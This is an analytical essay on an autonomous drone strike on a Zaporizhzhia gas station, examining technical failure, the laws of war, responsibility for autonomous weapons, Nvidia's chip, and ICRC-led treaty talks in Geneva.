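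Investigators have not said publicly why the drone crashed. Its camera may not have picked up the wall in time. The Molniya is a fixed-wing aircraft, so it can't stop and hover in front of an obstacle. A gust of wind or damage from defensive fire could also have pushed it into the building. The software may even have mistaken something on the wall for a tank, in which case a recognition error caused the steering failure. There is no evidence for that last explanation, so "AI misidentified its target" is not a fair summary of what happened.

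A human pilot with a good picture might have seen the building and flown around it. The pilot might also have seen someone running and turned toward empty ground, if there was time and the pilot wanted to. Even if the pilot did nothing, drone detectors might have picked up the radio link and given people at the station some warning, and Ukrainian jamming might have cut the link before the drone arrived.

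But human pilots also crash drones, and software is sometimes better at steering the final approach. A press feature reposted as *Ukranian Drones* describes how the attack on the warehouses in Borysivka ended. The operators lost command of their Bumblebee drone, but its software kept it pointed at the target building, and it exploded against an outside wall where human-piloted drones had missed. One success doesn't show that software is generally better, but it does show why the claim that a human would have steered better also needs evidence.

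A human pilot would have had the same order to attack a gas station. A skilled pilot following it would have flown past the wall and hit the propane tanks, perhaps killing more people than the drone did. Better software could have had the same result.

### Doing exactly what people intended

Turse noticed this problem in the plan for Moscow's airports. He wrote that passengers, airport staff and flight crews would be at risk even if the AI worked seamlessly. Better target recognition would not protect them if the airport itself was the target.

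The 2024 test near Bakhmut is a clearer case. Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes Kokhanovskyy, the Ukrainian drone developer, as saying of the drones, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If a farmer had walked into that area and been killed, the software would not have made an error, because it was set to attack whatever it found. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, said in France 24's *'Civilians will be put in harm's way' expert warns* (2026) that such a system "won't be able or won't be designed to discriminate" between a combatant and a child. Engineers might fix a system that fails to discriminate, but a system that was never designed to do so has no fault for them to correct.

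Sparrow emphasized the human choices behind the Zaporizhzhia strike more than most commentators did. He told Jacobin that the drone had "not an enormous amount of choice", because people had decided to fire it, picked the service station and chosen gas cylinders as the target. If the laws of war prohibited attacking that target, a more accurate drone would only have carried out the unlawful attack more reliably.

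People chose to send the drone to a gas station, which makes this strike a less clear case of losing control over AI than one by a weapon that behaves unpredictably. Some of the August commentary blurred this distinction. Darren Mann, a military surgeon, wrote in a letter summarised in AInauten's *Autonomous drones and the future of war in an AI-driven world* that loss of control over AI is already present in weapons, where it "kills a civilian today, not humanity tomorrow". That may be true of weapons that behave unpredictably.

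### The case for requiring AI in weapons

Some experts, whom Kramer did not name, draw the opposite lesson and want to require AI in future weapons so that the weapons can check a target before striking it.

This argument is serious because a gun crew can't change where an ordinary shell lands after firing it, even if a school bus has just stopped there. Bombs dropped from aircraft killed 105 civilians in Ukraine in July, while the drone at the gas station killed three. If a computer costing a few hundred dollars could prevent even a tenth of such deaths, it would save far more people than autonomous drones are so far known to have killed. The computer would sometimes be wrong, but an ordinary shell has no way to detect the bus at all, and car brakes are worth fitting even though they occasionally fail. On this view, an army that could afford weapons with cameras but chose weapons without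 them would be accepting deaths it could have avoided.

Even Sparrow says in his interview that it is hard to get too worried about modern anti-tank mines that can distinguish a tractor from an armoured vehicle. A farmer would certainly prefer such a mine to one that explodes under anything heavy.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the best-known named advocate of a similar view. He has argued for many years that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because a robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself. He has also supported a moratorium until machines can meet that standard, which is more cautious than demanding AI in every weapon now. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* for "meaningful human certification" of autonomous weapons instead of meaningful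 human control. She would require people to establish that a weapon works well enough before anyone uses it.

The argument for a requirement assumes that weapons with AI would replace blind ones, which is only sometimes true. The Russians who attacked Zaporizhzhia also had piloted drones, drones with last-mile guidance and drones that fly to preset coordinates. A drone that searches for its target might well be safer than a preset one, but it has no pilot who might see a person running and turn away. Cheap autonomous drones might also be used in addition to shells and bombs, in places an army would otherwise not have attacked. Since the alternative there is no attack, the drones would put more people in danger.

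Opponents can also make an unfair comparison by measuring AI against an attentive and well-informed human. People make terrible mistakes with weapons. According to a news feature copied in the AI Incident Database, even GPS-guided missiles and laser-guided bombs under human control have often struck the wrong place. Turse recalls an Intercept investigation, based on secret Pentagon documents, which found that 90 per cent of the people killed during one American drone campaign in Afghanistan were not the primary targets. Those people were not necessarily civilians, but the campaign was still far from precise.

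In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that soldiers misidentify people but still argues for human judgment. Ramos, who served in a US Army Ranger platoon, begins with a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. His position is consistent, since a person who makes mistakes can still catch some that software would miss. But it means supporters of human control need evidence about how often soldiers identify people correctly under pressure, just as supporters of AI need evidence about the software.

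The argument also depends on the assumption that a weapon able to see its target would have avoided the mistakes people worry about. One of Cummings's cases is NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. An American aircraft mistakenly dropped GPS-guided bombs on the building, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. A camera on the bomb might not have prevented this, because planners had the wrong address for the intended target, a Yugoslav government building. If they had loaded a picture of the building at that address, the camera would have matched it to the embassy and the bomb would still have hit it. The bomb would have needed a reliable picture of the correct building, or a list of prohibited targets that included the embassy's current location.

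A weapon can also use AI without letting it choose the target. A person could pick the target, and the software could be able only to cancel the attack. The case for requiring AI in weapons is mostly about this ability to cancel.

The same software produces very different results depending on whether it chooses targets or can only cancel attacks. In the invented example, letting it choose produced twice as many false targets as real ones. If a person chose and the software could only cancel, it would wrongly call off 5 per cent of attacks on real tanks, but it would also stop 98 per cent of attacks on things the person had mistaken for tanks. The true second figure would be lower, because an object that looks like a tank to a person will often look like one to the software. Even so, errors in this arrangement would mostly prevent attacks. The safety argument therefore supports using AI to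 cancel attacks much more strongly than it supports the kind of drone reportedly used at Zaporizhzhia.

A system for calling off an attack is useful only if the weapon can stop in time. Israel's Harpy can break off its attack when a radar stops transmitting, so the general idea is plausible. But detecting that a radar has gone silent is simpler than recognizing a child beside a vehicle. A heavy bomb falling at high speed may also have no room to change course by the time its camera can make out a person.

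A failed or abandoned attack can also cause harm. The drone on 6 July killed three people without reaching its target. A drone that calls off an attack over a city still carries its explosive and will run out of battery. It could disarm itself and fall, or fly to a field, but its makers would have to build that in, and it might still crash on the way.

Armies may not want their weapons to call off attacks often, because each cancelled attack wastes a drone and leaves an enemy in place. A commander who can adjust the software has a reason to let it strike on weaker evidence. A law that only required weapons to use AI would not prevent this. To be useful, the law would have to specify when a weapon must call off an attack.

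Software that detects distribution shift might help with one part of this. A drone could check whether its camera images still resemble its training data and abandon the attack if they don't, for instance in thick fog. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* tests existing tools for this and measures both how well they work and how long they take. A delay that doesn't matter on a search-and-rescue flight, the study's example, could be too long for a drone two seconds from impact.

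AI weapons could reduce total civilian deaths while moving the danger from villages near the front to cities farther away, which cheap drones that need no pilot can now reach. People in those cities might reasonably object even if fewer civilians died overall.

The kind of certification Cummings proposes would at least make the safety claim testable. A certifier could measure how many false targets the software reports per square kilometre in summer and winter, with civilians present and with someone trying to fool it. The certifier could also measure how often the software calls off an attack when it should. Neither Russia nor Ukraine seems to have published such figures for any drone in the war.

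## The laws of war, responsibility and calls for new rules

Under the laws of war, whether an attacker may blow up the propane tanks at a gas station depends on what people use the station for, who is likely to be there and what the attacker does to spare them. Even software that never mistook anything else for a propane tank could not make it lawful to attack the tanks at an ordinary gas station. Russia and Ukraine both belong to the main treaty on these points, the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, so the same rules apply to the strike in Zaporizhzhia and to Ukraine's own tests.

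### Three rules and one gas station

Distinction is the rule that attackers must tell civilians and civilian objects from military targets, and may aim only at military targets. The ICRC explains in its position paper that an object is a military target only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank or a warship usually qualifies because of what it is, while a gas station could qualify only because of how it is used, for example if army trucks regularly filled up there. If there is doubt about a place that civilians normally use, the treaty requires attackers to presume that it is civilian.

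Nobody has reported any military use of this station, and Russia has offered no justification for attacking it. Ukrainian air defence officials think the Russians were testing the drone. If so, that would make Russia's legal position worse, because the military advantage required by law must come from destroying the object, not from finding out whether the drone works.

Proportionality prohibits an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Lawyers judge this by what the attacker could foresee, so the three deaths don't by themselves make the strike disproportionate, and it could have broken the rule even if nobody had been hurt. If an army truck had been refuelling there that Monday morning, the attackers would have had to weigh the value of destroying it against the likely harm to people at the pumps, including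 from burning fuel or exploding propane. That harm would be hard to justify for one truck, though a fuel convoy on its way to the front would be a closer case.

The third rule, precautions in attack, requires attackers to do everything feasible to spare civilians. They must check that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that reduce the danger to civilians, and call off the attack if they learn that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible, taking military needs into account. Some precautions are easy to take. For example, an attacker who wanted to destroy the fuel tanks but spare the customers could have sent the drone at night, when far fewer people buy petrol.

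### What a human pilot would have changed

On the public facts, the strike would have been unlawful even if a human had piloted the drone. If the station was civilian, the people who chose it as a target and sent a weapon there broke the rule of distinction. Hitting a wall instead doesn't excuse the attack, because the rule prohibits directing an attack at a civilian object even if the attack fails.

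The legal difference that autonomy makes is easier to see in a hypothetical case where the station was a lawful target for part of the day. If Russian intelligence had expected a military fuel convoy to stop there at nine o'clock, a pilot who arrived at a quarter past nine and saw only a family car would have had to turn away. A drone looking for propane tanks would still find them and attack, even though the convoy that justified treating the station as a military target had left.

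For this reason, the ICRC thinks autonomous weapons are more likely to hit a civilian object unlawfully when an object's status depends on how people use it than when it is military by nature. Propane tanks are in the first, riskier group. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, which might also strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A weapon that detects the sound of a particular type of military submarine is much less likely to attack a merchant ship.

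Autonomy also means that the legal judgement has to be made earlier. The ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last time anyone can assess whether the attack is lawful. The people who launch it must therefore be satisfied that every strike it might make would be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. But if it began only when the software picked a target, nobody would be there to apply the law.

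The lack of a pilot matters most for the duty to take precautions. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon can't excuse an attacker from a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed. Russia has plenty of piloted drones, and a pilot could have looked at the forecourt before the drone dived. A Russian officer could reply that Ukraine jams piloted drones over the city, so using one wasn't practically possible. That reply would carry some weight if the target were an air-defence radar, but very little for a gas station, because an attacker who can't take the necessary precautions can also choose not to attack.

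### Whether machines would be interpreting the law

According to Kramer, rights groups and the Red Cross object that such weapons leave robots to interpret international law. When the drone arrives, only software is there to decide whether whatever is in front of the camera is a lawful target.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) already accepts the usual reply to the rights groups, that the law binds people and not machines. It says so in a summary of its paper. In the paper, it also objects to some supporters of these weapons describing them as making a "decision", because a person always decides to launch. Its complaint is that people can't comply with the law if they don't know what the weapon will hit, or when.

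This version is stronger because it doesn't depend on the claim that a drone interprets anything. Whoever decided that the drone should attack propane tanks made one legal judgement in advance for every tank it might meet. Under the law, attackers are expected to make a fresh judgement each time, and the ICRC doubts that anyone can reduce such judgements to a target profile. Its example is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he means to sell them, he remains protected from attack, but if he means to help the other side, soldiers may attack him during the theft. His actions would look the same on camera in both cases.

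Surrender is just as hard to detect with a sensor, because a soldier putting down a rifle can look much like one about to raise it. Even governments disagree about what a white flag means. France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk.

These examples are a stronger objection to Ukraine's 2024 test near Bakhmut than to the Russian drone. By the developer's account, the Ukrainian quadcopters attacked whatever they found. A wounded or surrendering soldier in that area would have been legally protected but would have had no way to show this to anyone. The ICRC warns that using such weapons against people in large numbers could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting so that no one survives, though ten drones may be too few for that. Ukraine left a harder legal problem to its software than Russia did, even though Russia's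 choice of target was much worse.

The ICRC's argument has a limit, because soldiers have always had to judge some things in advance. A gun crew that shells a crossroads doesn't know exactly who will be there when the shell lands. Such judgements become unreliable as the area, the time and the list of possible targets grow. When a drone looks for a few kinds of object at one gas station, there are few possible outcomes, and nearly all of them are foreseeable. The people who launched it can't plausibly say they had no idea what it might do.

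Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser in the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told UNITED24 Media, "There's a need, clearly, for clarity." The interview was published on 19 August, five days before the Times report, so she wasn't reacting to the strike. Clarity is needed because governments disagree about what existing law already requires of autonomous weapons. Hinds had been pressing for a binding treaty by 2026 since at least 2024, when Swissinfo published *We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons*. But an attack on a civilian gas station is one of the clearer cases, and governments can condemn it without a new treaty.

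### The responsibility gap

The ICRC's paper leaves aside whether anyone could actually answer for an unlawful killing by such a weapon. Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who told Jacobin that the Zaporizhzhia drone had little choice, made this the centre of *Killer Robots* (2007), the best-known statement of what philosophers call the responsibility gap. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. Sparrow thinks we owe this even to our enemies, because killing them while nobody answers for it treats their lives as worthless.
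2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses targets in ways that neither its designers nor its commander can fully predict or control.
3. It is unfair to blame the designers for a choice they couldn't control, especially if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong thing.
4. It is unfair to blame the commander, whose orders didn't determine the choice either.
5. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer and so nobody can really punish it.
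6. Nobody can fairly answer for the deaths, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control completely but not responsible enough to be blamed themselves. He has in mind future machines that learn from experience and act on reasons of their own. He accepts that an officer is responsible when a simpler weapon goes wrong, as when a shell lands in the wrong place.

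Many critics reject the fourth step. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that he can't predict what it will do has made a choice, and we often blame people for taking reckless risks with things they don't control. If someone lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground, he is to blame for the bite, even though the dog chose the victim. Sparrow can answer that this covers only reckless launches. A commander who carefully uses a weapon that has passed every sensible test may not be reckless, even if it kills someone.

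Marcus Schulzke objects in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that Sparrow looks for one person to take all the blame. He argues that armies already divide responsibility along the chain of command, and that officers, political leaders and developers can each answer for the part they controlled. This seems right, but when twenty people each have a small share of the responsibility, a court may find that none of them did enough to be convicted.

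Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller dispute the first step of the argument in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They argue that the main moral question is whether the technology distributes risk fairly, and that some autonomous weapons could meet that standard. People sometimes die in accidents for which nobody is to blame, such as the collapse of a properly built bridge, and we don't conclude that building bridges is wrong. The analogy is weaker in war, since the people under a drone never agreed to its use and don't benefit from it. But it shows that a death for which nobody is to blame doesn't always mean that someone acted wrongly.

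The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should owe compensation for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when no individual is guilty of a crime. Something like this formally exists for Ukraine, but Russia has not agreed to pay. The Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023, accepts claims from people who have lost close relatives in the war, regardless of whether a pilot or software picked the target.

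### The commander who chose the gas station

The responsibility gap is small in this strike. Someone chose a gas station in a city, and if the Ukrainian account is right, the software only picked an object within it. A commander can't call the machine's choice unforeseeable when the order would most likely cause an explosion among pumps and propane tanks. The collision with the wall is a weak defense too, since anyone who flies an explosive drone between buildings can foresee that it may hit one.

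The responsibility gap would be wider if an army sent the same type of drone to look for tanks over a district, after good test results, and it hit a school bus. The commander would have ordered an attack on a military target, and the developers might have disclosed the error rate. Each could say that the deaths were within a margin of error that someone else had approved. Sparrow's argument fits that case much better than the one in Zaporizhzhia.

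The more ordinary obstacle is that nobody has publicly named the commander or the unit, which is also true of many strikes by piloted drones. Autonomy could make the evidence worse, because a drone without a link to an operator leaves no pilot to question and no video. But it could also provide evidence that prosecutors rarely get from a pilot. If investigators did read the target classes from the drone's computer, they have a written record, made before the launch, of what people wanted it to attack.

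### The developers who chose the target class

Someone also gave the drone its list of target classes, but it isn't known whether this was an engineer at a factory, a programmer in the unit or an officer who asked for propane tanks. An engineer who trained a general detector for fuel tanks could argue that military depots have them too. That defence would fail if the engineer knew that the drones were going to gas stations in Zaporizhzhia, and the engineer could then be complicit in the attack.

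Countries that are party to the Additional Protocol must also review whether a new weapon would break the law in its normal or expected use before they use it. The ICRC thinks they must repeat the review when a software change affects how the weapon selects targets. If Russia reviewed this drone, it has not published the result. Since the list included "propane tanks", a reviewer should at least have asked where the army planned to fly the drone.

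Some governments and companies hope to solve these problems by building legal limits into the software. In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute warn that states may rely too heavily on industry for this, and they call for clear legal responsibilities as well. The strike supports their caution, because the drone might still have killed the three people beside a wall even if its developer had programmed it never to attack people.

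### Nvidia and the chip

Nvidia is the only company in the story that has answered publicly. It told Kramer that the Jetson Orin is a consumer-grade product with many beneficial uses, and that resellers offer it widely although Nvidia itself doesn't sell it in Russia.

This is a fairly good defence against blame for the three deaths. Nvidia didn't choose the station or write the target classes, and the same module can run a warehouse robot. Complicity in a crime generally requires knowing about it, and the company can't know what each buyer will do with such a cheap computer. If selling a general-purpose part were enough to make a company responsible, the makers of the drone's camera, battery and motor would be responsible too.

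It is a weaker answer for future sales. Investigators have found these computers in several types of Russian weapon, so the company now knows that some of its resale channels lead there. It is fair to ask the company which distributors sold the recovered modules, whether it stopped supplying them and whether it looks into unusual bulk orders. Such measures would not keep every module out of Russia, but a seller can have a duty to make diversion harder even if it can't prevent it.

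Semafor treated the module as an example of how hard it is to deny technology to America's adversaries. Any specific demand that officials or campaigners made of Nvidia over this strike drew little coverage. The best-known official demand, the Chip Security Act, is older and concerns more powerful products. The American senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and it would require advanced AI chips under export control to have a way of verifying their location. That August, Nvidia publicly rejected calls to build kill switches or backdoors into its chips. A law written for data-centre processors probably would not cover a hobbyist's computer, and a location check may be of little use in a drone that never connects to a network.

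### What the Red Cross wants in a treaty

The ICRC wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapons: those whose effects people can't adequately understand, predict or explain, and those that target people directly. Its representative Gisel stressed in August that it does not want to ban every autonomous weapon, according to Al-Monitor (2026). For the others it proposes limits. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, where no civilians are present, and for a limited time and over a limited area. A person would have to be able to supervise them and step in, or they would need a way to destroy or disarm themselves.

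The Zaporizhzhia drone might not fall under either ban, because its target was most likely propane tanks, not people, and outsiders can't tell how predictable its software was. It would clearly break the limits, because propane tanks aren't military by nature and the station was full of civilians. A treaty with only the two bans might be easier to agree on, but it might not cover the best-documented case so far of an autonomous drone killing civilians.

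The proposed limits would also restrict some lawful attacks. An army that sent a drone to find rocket launchers on the edge of a town would have to keep a person in contact with it or wait until the civilians had left, even if software might have struck more accurately than artillery. Supporters of requiring AI in weapons would object that more people would die as a result. The ICRC answers that a clear line is easier to follow than a case-by-case judgement, and that armies mostly stay within this one already.

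New rules may also fail to restrain a country that already breaks the old ones. Landmines are the usual precedent. States restricted them in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, and in 1997 most states banned anti-personnel mines. The ICRC credits the ban with vastly reducing the number of victims, although Russia and the United States never joined it. But in 2025 Ukraine announced it was suspending its obligations under the ban, and the three Baltic states, Finland and Poland decided to leave, all because of Russia. Such a treaty can change what most armies do, but it is weakest when a country thinks its survival is at stake.

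### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other arms. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In June 2026 the ICRC (2026) called on member countries to use their November review conference to start negotiations on a new protocol. On 28 August, four days after the Times report, the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding agreement should contain.

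Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, had already reported on 4 September that US and Russian resistance made an agreement doubtful. But in October a group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The United States preferred to let each country impose its own controls under existing law.

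Russia blocked the agenda on 16 November, the first day of the conference, and delegates carried on informally to get around the veto. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and that EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the text was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigned for a treaty, so the tone is partisan, but the sequence of events is useful. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday, the proposal had become a "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed able to explain. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, it was an "instrument", though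 the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. both phrases had been removed, reportedly because Russia objected.

That left an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which could be binding or optional, with a report due in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but admitted that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC said it regretted the outcome.

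The campaigners' reading is more convincing. The talks can now produce a text, but Russia and the United States can each still veto it in 2028. Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to negotiate them elsewhere. Most countries did that for landmines, and the result would probably be similar, with many countries following the treaty and the main military powers staying out of it.

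No delegate seems to have cited the Zaporizhzhia strike on the record. Neither ABC News nor Løvold mentions it, and Stanciuc reports only that campaigners said such weapons had already been tested or used in Ukraine and Gaza. Someone may have raised it in the closed meetings where delegates did much of the work. The public silence is still surprising, because Russia, the country accused of the strike, was also the one blocking negotiations. Delegates may have avoided mentioning the strike publicly because Ukraine has tested such drones too, or because governments trying to win Russia's consent had little to gain from accusing it.

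Three days after the conference ended, the Red Cross president took the matter to the UN Security Council, where Russia also has a veto. Spoljaric (2026) insisted in *ICRC president* that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of war beyond human control.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China also discussed the subject in November, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

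A shared commitment by the two countries with the most advanced AI could matter more than a text from Geneva, if they wrote it down and defined it. The word "involved" is as vague as "human element". If it means that a person approves each target, the commitment would rule out the kind of drone that Ukrainian officials describe. But if people only have to take part somewhere in the attack, the strike on the gas station would meet the commitment, because Russians picked the location.
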